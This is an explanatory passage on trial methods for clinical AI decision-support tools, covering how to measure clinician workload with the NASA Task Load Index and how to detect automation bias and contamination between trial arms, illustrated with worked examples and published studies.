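The problem is worse when events are even rarer. PECARN, an American research network for children's emergency care, describes a sepsis model that, at 90% sensitivity, would flag 58 children for each one who developed sepsis. Fewer than 0.4% of emergency department visits involved sepsis.

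### The NASA Task Load Index

The usual measure of mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on six scales, each commonly scored from 0 to 100. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations.

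In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and the number of times a person chooses a scale becomes its weight. The overall score is

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

These are invented answers from a doctor after a difficult admission:

| Scale | What it covers | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
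|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | How well the task went, from good (0) to bad (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 30 | 1 | 30 |

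The products add up to 970, so the weighted score is about 65. Many researchers now skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the six ratings, which here gives a "raw" score of 50. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* explains that the weighting takes time and complicates the calculation. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that some research has found the two scores highly correlated. They can still differ a lot for one person, as they do here, so a trial has to use the same version throughout.

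A single score means little without a comparison. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites an analysis in which the middle half of scores in medical studies lay between 39 and 61. The timing of the questionnaire also matters, because a nurse who answers at the end of a twelve-hour shift may mostly remember the worst hour. The index is widely used, but Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) found in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* that few studies had checked its validity in health care.

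### Work that moves to someone else

A tool may reduce one group's workload by shifting work to another. The sepsis alert in the Cleveland trial, for example, also went to a pharmacist. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes an alert that interrupts the nurse and prompts clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle". One clinician told Khan and Schnipper that nurses should be able to order antiseptic wipes, so that the prompt for them would no longer go to the person writing the patient's other orders. That might be sensible, but nurses would then have to do the work.

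If a tool saves two doctors 20 minutes each per shift but adds six minutes of work for each of ten nurses, the doctors save 40 minutes in total and the nurses lose 60. A trial that surveyed only the doctors would appear successful. The hospital might still want the tool if doctors' time was scarcer than nurses', but it could make that choice only if the trial had measured both groups.

In *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system*, Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026) measured workload separately for each role. They randomised 18 teams to manage a simulated cardiac arrest in a child with either a standard pocket card or a system that showed prompts on headsets and a wall screen. Each team had a leader, a nurse preparing drugs and a nurse keeping the record.

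| Role | Difference in raw NASA-TLX score with the system (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Team leader | −15.0 (−27.0 to −4.6) |
| Documenting nurse | −13.7 (−26.7 to −0.4) |
| Medication nurse | −12.8 (−26.4 to 1.0) |

The data don't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the system did not affect the medication nurses' workload. The estimated reduction was nearly as large as for the other two roles, and with nine people per role in each arm, the trial was too small to show that the roles differed. The overall score also doesn't show that the leaders rated physical demand about ten points higher with the system, perhaps because they were wearing a headset.

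AI can also replace one task with another for the same clinician. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot study of AI summaries of patients' records, clinicians had less to type but had to correct errors in 40% of cases. The study found no definite fall in mental load. Gong and colleagues call such correction work "verification burden", and none of the 21 studies in their review measured it with a validated instrument.

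### Few trials in critical care

Few randomised trials in critical care have measured workload. Gong and colleagues searched up to January 2026 and found 21 studies, of which 13 tested scribes and only three tested decision support. Two of those three were randomised simulations, and both found a lower load with the tool. In one, on replacing blood after major trauma, the NASA-TLX score was 57.1 with the software and 64.5 with paper guidance. The third study introduced a sepsis alert in a children's emergency department, where the score rose from 43 to 57. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on decision support as very low. Data on the use of scribes in intensive care are also very limited, according to Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*.

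A Korean pilot comes closer to what is needed. Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a cluster-randomised crossover study of 15 physicians at Seoul National University Hospital. The physicians had their usual resources, such as colleagues, guidelines and textbooks, in every work period, and could also use ChatGPT in some of them. The study ran from December 2025 to May 2026, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

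The crossover design suits a workload questionnaire because it compares each doctor's scores with their own, and two doctors may score the same workload differently. But the registry entry lists only questionnaires, which also covered satisfaction, confidence and learning. The physicians knew when they had ChatGPT, and those who liked it may have reported a lower workload because of that. Someone also had to remove identifying details from the clinical information before entering it into ChatGPT, and logs or an observer would have measured that time better than a questionnaire. With 15 participants, the pilot can mainly show whether a larger trial is feasible.

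### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Clinicians can like a tool that doesn't reduce their workload. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* tested software for treating severely injured patients in simulated emergencies. Most users rated the interface positively, and several felt more confident, but the average raw NASA-TLX workload score was 35.0 with the software and 34.7 without it.

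Opinions about AI in general are even weaker evidence. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Although 63% agreed that AI makes care more efficient, only 39% had ever used AI in their clinical work, so many were stating an expectation rather than reporting experience.

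The survey is more informative about trust. Three-quarters of respondents said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Low trust could limit how much effort AI saves, because a doctor who doesn't trust a recommendation has to work through the case anyway. Respondents also rated it most important that a tool not disrupt their workflow.

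The researchers then interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them pairs of mock alerts about a choice of intravenous fluid. Ten preferred an alert that let them accept or reject the change over one that made the change automatically and left them to cancel it. Eight preferred wording that did not mention AI. Darla and colleagues call this A/B testing, but unlike the NYU Langone trials of alert design, it was not randomised. Everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and the two alerts in each pair differed in several ways.

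Darla and colleagues warn of a "preference-effectiveness paradox", in which the alerts that clinicians prefer are not the ones that work best. Optional alerts are less disruptive but easier to miss. The study did not measure workload, and the researchers describe its findings as exploratory. Several of them also work on the trial of the tool on which the mock alerts were based.

Early workload scores tend to overstate a tool's benefit, because the first users are often volunteers who wanted it and a support team is on hand to fix problems. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that average NASA-TLX scores in a group of emergency departments fell from 72.1 to 31.9 after they adopted an AI scribe. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, and they were mostly different people. All 15 were active users of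 the scribe, so the second average excluded anyone who had tried it and given up.

Training can lower workload by itself. In Cheng and colleagues' trial, teams with the new system talked through a cardiac arrest scenario before the simulation. The other teams had the same time to study the pocket card and discuss their approach, which may have been less useful practice. Unfamiliarity raises workload, since a new tool usually takes longer to use in the first week than in the tenth. Researchers can address both problems by giving each arm equivalent training, excluding a settling-in period fixed in advance, and repeating the measurements after several months. Most studies of scribes have followed clinicians for three months or less, according to Gong and colleagues.

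### When is a lower workload good news?

A lower workload is a benefit in itself when the tool removes work that did nothing for patients, such as copying results between screens or repeatedly dismissing the same alert. A hospital shouldn't have to show that such a tool saves lives, as long as it has reasonable evidence that care is no worse. The benefit may not last, though, if managers respond by giving each nurse more patients.

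A fall in mental effort is harder to interpret when the tool gives advice. A doctor who accepts a recommendation without checking it will report little effort, which may be a sign of automation bias. Wrong advice can lower the NASA-TLX workload score further if it reassures the doctor, who may then feel that the task went well and report little frustration.

Researchers can test whether clinicians are checking the tool's advice less by using vignettes and simulations, where they know which advice is wrong. Clinicians who still check should find cases with wrong advice harder. If the tool reduces their effort just as much in those cases, and they make more errors in them, they have probably saved effort by checking less.

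A higher workload isn't always a failure either. Some of the 14-point rise after the children's sepsis alert may have come from examining and treating children whom staff would otherwise have missed. It may equally have come from false alarms. A workload score can't separate the two, so researchers would also need to know how many alerts were true and what staff did about them.

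## How can a trial detect automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite evidence that the tool is wrong. A trial that reports only average accuracy can miss this bias, because a tool that is usually right may raise clinicians' average accuracy while making them less accurate in the cases it gets wrong.

### How an average can hide harm

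Suppose clinicians assess 100 cases and the AI is right in 90 of them. Without its advice, the clinicians are right in 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 80% of the cases it gets wrong.

| | Cases | Clinicians right without advice | Clinicians right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90 | 72 | 86 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but accuracy in the cases the AI gets wrong falls from 80% to 40%. On these figures the tool is probably still worth having, unless the four extra mistakes are much more dangerous than the 14 it prevents.

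Clinicians scored 90%, the same as if they had accepted every recommendation. The four cases in which they rejected good advice offset the four in which they avoided the AI's mistake, so their own judgement did not raise the score.

The benefit depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is a, and clinicians go on responding to right and wrong advice as they do in the table, then

accuracy with advice = a × (86 ÷ 90) + (1 − a) × (4 ÷ 10)

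This equals 80%, the unaided figure, when a is 72%. Below that, clinicians do worse with the tool than without it. A model can lose that much accuracy after a change in its data, as the kidney ultrasound model described earlier did. Clinicians might notice and rely on it less, but in intensive care they often don't find out whether a recommendation was right.

### Commission, omission and sensible reliance

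A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by giving more fluid to a patient whose lungs are already filling with it. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem, such as a patient's deterioration, because the tool did not flag it.

Automation bias can greatly increase errors of omission. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors. The sepsis experiments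 by Festor's and Sivaraman's groups tested bad recommendations but not missing ones, so they provide little evidence about how staff respond when an alert fails to fire.

Researchers need a different design to detect errors of omission, in which clinicians miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. If clinicians must decide before seeing the tool's output, they have already assessed the patient, so the lack of an alert can no longer lead them to skip that assessment. Researchers should instead compare decisions on the same cases with the tool on and off, without asking for an initial decision.

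A clinician can follow wrong advice without being biased. One who is right 80% of the time and defers to a tool that is right 90% of the time is acting sensibly, even though the tool will sometimes be wrong. To attribute an error to automation bias, researchers have to show that the clinician had evidence against the advice, such as a high blood pressure when the tool recommended a large dose of vasopressor.

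The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally under both labels. The harm matters to a hospital in both cases, but warning staff about AI in particular may not help much if they defer to any confident adviser.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians who could use it had a median of 76%. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or failed to get them out of the model, but the trial didn't measure which. If a trial counted only the cases where accepting advice was harmful, a tool that everybody ignored would appear safest.

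### Who was right before the advice?

When researchers record a decision before and after the advice, they can sort cases by whether the clinician's first answer and the advice were right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could change their own. These are the numbers of decisions, some of them worked out from the published totals:

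| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 decisions. There was nothing to correct. | 48 decisions. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 and abandoned it in 17. |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 decisions. Physicians corrected their answer in 110 and did not in 61. | 44 decisions. None ended up right. |

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI advice. They took good advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong (110 of 171) and resisted bad advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right (31 of 48). Chanda and colleagues argue that this is selective reliance, because physicians who always deferred would have a first rate near 100% and a second near zero. The second rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 51% to 78%, because it is based on only 48 cases.

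Only cases in the top right-hand cell can show a doctor abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. The bottom right-hand cell matters too, because a tool that repeats a doctor's mistake may make the doctor less likely to reconsider it. A before-and-after comparison can't measure that effect without an arm in which doctors review the case a second time without advice.

That extra arm would also show how often people change their minds anyway. Physicians in this study abandoned a right answer 23 times in all, so six of those changes must have come when CORA was also right.

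### Weight of advice and its limits

A drug dose is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers who study dosing often measure how far the advice changed the clinician's chosen dose. The influence score introduced earlier, (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial), is called the weight of advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) discuss several limits of this measure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. It is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If a doctor plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 110 and settles on 130, the score is 3, although the change is small. If the recommendation is 200 and the doctor drops from 100 to 80, the score is −0.2. Many researchers reset such scores to 0 or 1, which stops a few extreme values from dominating the average but can hide real reactions against the advice.

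An average score can also hide differences between doctors. If half of them adopt the advice completely and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway towards the advice. Moving halfway can be sensible, as in the "advice adaptation" that Sivaraman's group described.

The weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was right, so researchers have to report it separately for good and bad advice. Even then, decisions with the same score can differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice, which gives a score of 0.2. If the tool recommends 0.15, the final dose is 0.11. If it recommends 1.00, the final dose is 0.28, almost three times the original plan.

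### Dangerous advice in a simulated unit

The Imperial College simulation described earlier, which covered 228 scenarios, had a similar result. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. However, vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses changed less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour compared with 80.

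Festor and colleagues put more emphasis on asking physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior doctor would have rejected the advice.

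The study's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, but only the first figure includes requests for help. Physicians asked for help in 40% of scenarios before they saw any advice, 36% after safe advice and 57% after unsafe advice, so some of those requests had little to do with the recommendation. The fairer comparison is 83% with 29%, which still shows that physicians could tell safe advice from unsafe advice fairly well.

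The unsafe advice was probably easier to reject than it would be on a ward. Physicians faced no time pressure and saw a high share of dangerous advice. The invented doses were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised the share that physicians stopped. A real model may recommend a dose that is only moderately wrong, or make errors mainly in unusual patients. If such errors occur only once a month, staff also have less reason to be on guard than physicians who see two extreme doses in six patients.

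The false alarms also matter more when unsafe advice is rare. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and physicians respond as they did in the simulation. They would stop about eight of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the safe ones. Rejecting safe advice does no harm if the physician's own plan is equally good, but it removes much of the reason for having the tool.

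When the nurse argued for dangerous advice, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. Two is too few to estimate how often colleagues would sway each other on a real unit, where a nurse and doctor may have worked together for years.

Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians gives some idea of how they responded to bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports an average of 962 gaze fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on the AI screen in unsafe scenarios and 704 in safe ones. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The four explanations on the screen, which included a list of the factors that had most influenced the advice, drew 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to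 rule out a real difference.

Physicians did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have needed to, because they had just assessed the patient and the unsafe doses were extreme. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Gaze also did not predict how far the advice moved their doses, so eye tracking can't replace measuring the decision itself.

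### Three experiments with wrong advice

Studies of diagnosis have found larger effects. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians on vignettes of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

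Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). If clinicians always responded this way, the overall benefit would disappear once about a fifth of the predictions were biased. All the clinicians saw the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison a little, but hardly enough to explain a fall of 11 points.

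In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a grade and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

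| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not measure how radiologists performed without AI. Suppose inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time unaided. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 points of the gap would be the benefit of right suggestions. Neighbouring BI-RADS grades can also be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion has more influence than it would on a clear-cut question.

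Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI model, with the errors it happened to make. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with the model's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

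In another 29 assessments, correct AI advice led the expert to change a wrong answer to a right one. By this measure, changes towards the AI's side of the threshold did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates were on average closer to the truth with the AI. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People rarely give the same estimate two weeks apart, and an expert who first said 26% might have said 24% the second time without the AI. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

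The researchers also set a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Experts went wrong after wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 assessments each), but when they did, their estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. Across all the assisted images, they gave the advice slightly more weight under time pressure. This is modest evidence that the Imperial physicians, who had no deadline, would have done worse on a busy night.

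### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Much of the variation comes from what researchers count. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned 17 correct answers, which is 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, defines automation bias more broadly, as any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

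The 100 cases at the start of this discussion show how much the definition matters. Suppose that when the AI was wrong, no clinician changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and that every wrong answer matched the AI's. The same behaviour then gives these results:

| What researchers count | Result | Similar measure in |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers turned wrong, as a share of all decisions | 4 of 100 (4%) | Rosbach and colleagues |
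| Fall in accuracy from the unaided level when the AI is wrong | 40 points | Jabbour and colleagues (2023) |
| Right answers turned wrong, as a share of right first answers that met wrong advice | 4 of 8 (50%) | Chanda and colleagues |
| Gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice | 56 points | Dratsch and colleagues |
| Answers matching the AI's mistake, as a share of cases with wrong advice | 6 of 10 (60%) | The breast imaging study |

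The first measure also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a very accurate tool will score well even if people use it uncritically. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2% of assisted observations. That is reassuring about total harm in the trial, but it doesn't show that the pathologists would have caught an error when one occurred.

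Some errors are also easier to spot than others. An intensive care doctor can recognise an absurd vasopressor dose at once, while a radiologist checking a suggested BI-RADS grade has to repeat the grading. Experience helps people resist errors in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false findings from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share among very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 such ratings.

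No single figure for automation bias would therefore apply to all clinicians and tools. A sepsis team planning a trial would learn more from a small experiment using its own tool's typical mistakes than from any of these percentages.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

A trial can test whether showing why a model gave its advice helps clinicians notice when the reasons are bad. In the 2023 trial of respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues randomised clinicians to see the predictions with or without images explaining them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval for the improvement −2.7 to 7.2).

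Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

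Citations can cause the same problem. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not randomise the citations, so part of this difference may arise because physicians who already found an answer convincing were more likely to see support for it. Still, citing a real source could plausibly make a wrong answer more persuasive.

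Dratsch also suggested showing how confident the system is, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing confidence levels improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

Clinicians who commit to a plan before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two, but they may also defend a bad plan against good advice. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared deciding first with seeing the advice first, and clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources both as a first and as a second opinion. Neither result settles whether deciding first protects against wrong advice, because an overall score combines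 cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong.

A tool could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Developers usually assume that clinicians then decide as if they had no tool. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. In one arm, clinicians saw all the model's predictions. In the other, the software hid the wrong ones and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

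| For conditions with doubtful predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when none was needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when it was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They could also still see predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have distracted them. If either happened, withholding replaced an error of commission with one of omission.

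The experiment also made this approach unusually likely to succeed, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. In practice, the diagnoses would not be known in advance, so clinicians would still see some wrong predictions. Missed treatment rose by two points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 among the rest. Experience might help, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

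Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course therefore did not fully protect them from automation bias. It may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Researchers could test this by randomising the training as well as the errors.

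Of these four remedies, withholding advice has the clearest evidence of benefit, but it also causes measurable harm. Hospitals should test any remedy on cases where the tool is wrong before assuming that it makes the tool safe.

### What can a live trial measure instead?

Researchers can plant errors in a simulation because nobody receives the treatment. On a live unit, deliberately showing a wrong dose would expose the patient to harm with no prospect of benefit. The researchers could try to intercept the order, but a busy team might act first, and staff who learned of the test would trust the tool differently afterwards. These problems are probably one reason only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings.

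A live trial can detect automation bias using the tool's naturally occurring mistakes if the tool also runs in the comparison arm with its output hidden (silent mode). Afterwards, a panel blinded to trial arm identifies the patients for whom the tool was wrong, and the researchers compare doctors' decisions about those patients between arms. If doctors make more mistakes when the wrong output is displayed, the display caused the difference, provided that the trial was properly randomised and the tool did not influence which patients the panel identified.

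To meet that last condition, the panel should judge the output against what could have been known at the time. Otherwise, early treatment could make a correct sepsis warning look like a false alarm, as it could under the NAVOY trial's design. The method works better for diagnoses and alerts than for vasopressor doses, because a panel may not agree on which doses are wrong.

Detecting automation bias also takes many patients. To detect a fall in correct decisions from 80% to 70%, a trial needs about 290 patients per arm for whom the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong for one patient in ten, that means about 2,900 patients per arm. Detecting errors of omission takes even more. If 10% of patients develop sepsis and the tool misses a fifth of them, only one patient in 50 is a missed case, and the trial needs about 14,500 patients per arm. Randomising whole units would raise these numbers further.

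A trial of a poor model would have more missed cases to study. Sánchez cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool used in hundreds of American hospitals, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. In a trial of such a tool, researchers could compare how long the patients it missed waited for antibiotics in each arm. A longer wait in the arm with alerts switched on would suggest that staff had taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient did not have sepsis.

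If researchers randomise individual patients, the same nurses receive alerts for some patients but not for others. A nurse who forgets which patients are in which arm may watch those without alerts less closely. The trial would then worsen care in the comparison arm and make the tool look better than it is.

Trials with fewer patients can track how staff respond to the tool. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with it or override it, but says that this monitoring needs testing as a safety measure. An override rate of 5% could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody checks it. The rate is more informative if reviewers also judge a random sample of accepted and rejected advice to estimate how often staff accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Logs can also show whether a doctor opened the relevant results before accepting the advice, but not whether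 the doctor thought about them.

Researchers running a live trial could also give staff in both arms a few written vignettes with planted errors, before the tool goes live and again after six months. If only the staff who had used the tool became worse at spotting its mistakes, that would suggest that months of mostly good advice had made them less careful. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and it lasted two weeks.

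## What if some clinicians and patients meet the tool more than others?

Researchers can switch a tool on in one arm of a trial, but they can't make staff in that arm look at it or stop staff in the other arm from hearing about it. Unequal exposure is any difference, between arms or within one, in how much clinicians or patients encounter the tool. One form is contamination, in which the tool influences people in the comparison arm.

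### Which way does each form bias the result?

| What happens | Usual effect on the measured difference |
|---|---|
| Clinicians in the comparison arm learn from the tool | Too small |
| Patients move between units in different arms | Too small, unless sicker patients tend to move in one direction |
| Staff who have the tool ignore it | Smaller than the effect of using it |
| Use varies by shift or seniority | Right on average for this mix of staff, possibly wrong for another |
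| Clinicians in the comparison arm use a general chatbot privately | Too small as a test of AI against no AI |

A trial can understate a tool's harms in the same ways as its benefits.

Contamination normally dilutes an effect because it makes treatment in the two arms more alike, as *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains. But *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* notes that this holds only when contamination is symmetrical. Asymmetrical contamination, which the paper describes as more plausible, can shrink or exaggerate the effect. For example, the nurses mentioned earlier would exaggerate it by watching patients without alerts less closely.

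Few figures exist on how common contamination is in trials of decision support. In mental health trials, about one in eight participants in the comparison arm typically received the treatment under test, according to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*. The main causes were clinicians who treated patients in both arms and conversations between people in different arms. Both are routine in intensive care, but the figure is only a rough guide because a doctor can pass on a tip from an alert more easily than a course of therapy.

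Doctors' private use of chatbots is a newer problem. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which physicians' use of AI surged this year, with many using it to make clinical decisions. In the planned POC-AI-ICU trial of ChatGPT, a doctor in the comparison arm could ask a chatbot on their phone about a patient. The trial would then compare a service run by the hospital with whatever doctors already do on their own. A hospital might reasonably want that comparison if the researchers can say how common private use was, but doctors may not admit to it if the hospital forbids it.

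When some staff use a tool more than others, a trial's result is harder to apply elsewhere. Suppose junior doctors use a tool for 80% of their decisions and improve by five percentage points when they do, while consultants gain nothing from it. If juniors make half the decisions in the trial, the average benefit is two points. On a unit where juniors make only a tenth of the decisions, it would be 0.4 points.

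### Intention-to-treat and dilution

In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count everyone in the arm to which they were assigned, whether or not anyone used the tool. *Impact of telelactation services on breastfeeding outcomes among Black and Latinx parents*, a protocol for a trial of remote breastfeeding support, notes that this measures the effect of assignment, not of use. Intention-to-treat is usually the right main analysis because it keeps the randomised groups intact.

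Suppose using a tool raises the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 64%. Staff use it for 60% of patients in the tool arm and, through contamination, for 20% in the comparison arm.

- Tool arm: 60 + 0.6 × 4 = 62.4% correct
- Comparison arm: 60 + 0.2 × 4 = 60.8% correct

The observed difference is 1.6 points, or 0.4 of the full benefit. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of that fraction, so the trial needs 1 ÷ 0.4², or 6.25, times as many patients. In this example, that means about 14,500 per arm instead of about 2,300. A trial of that size would have enough power, but its estimate would still centre on 1.6 points.

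If a hospital installed the tool everywhere and staff used it for 60% of patients, care would improve by 2.4 points compared with having no tool. This figure is closer to what the hospital needs to know than 1.6 or four. It includes the effect of low use in the tool arm, because the hospital would have reluctant staff too, but excludes the effect of contamination, because the hospital would have no comparison arm.

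### Getting from 1.6 back to four

If researchers know how often staff used the tool in each arm, they can estimate the effect of using it:

effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use = 1.6 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 4

Statisticians call this an instrumental variable analysis, with random assignment as the instrument. *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention*, a protocol for a maternal health trial in Madagascar, plans one to account for women in the intervention arm who don't use the scheme and women in the control arm who do. *HeLP-Diabetes*, a protocol for a trial of an online programme, planned one to estimate the benefit among people who would use the programme a certain amount.

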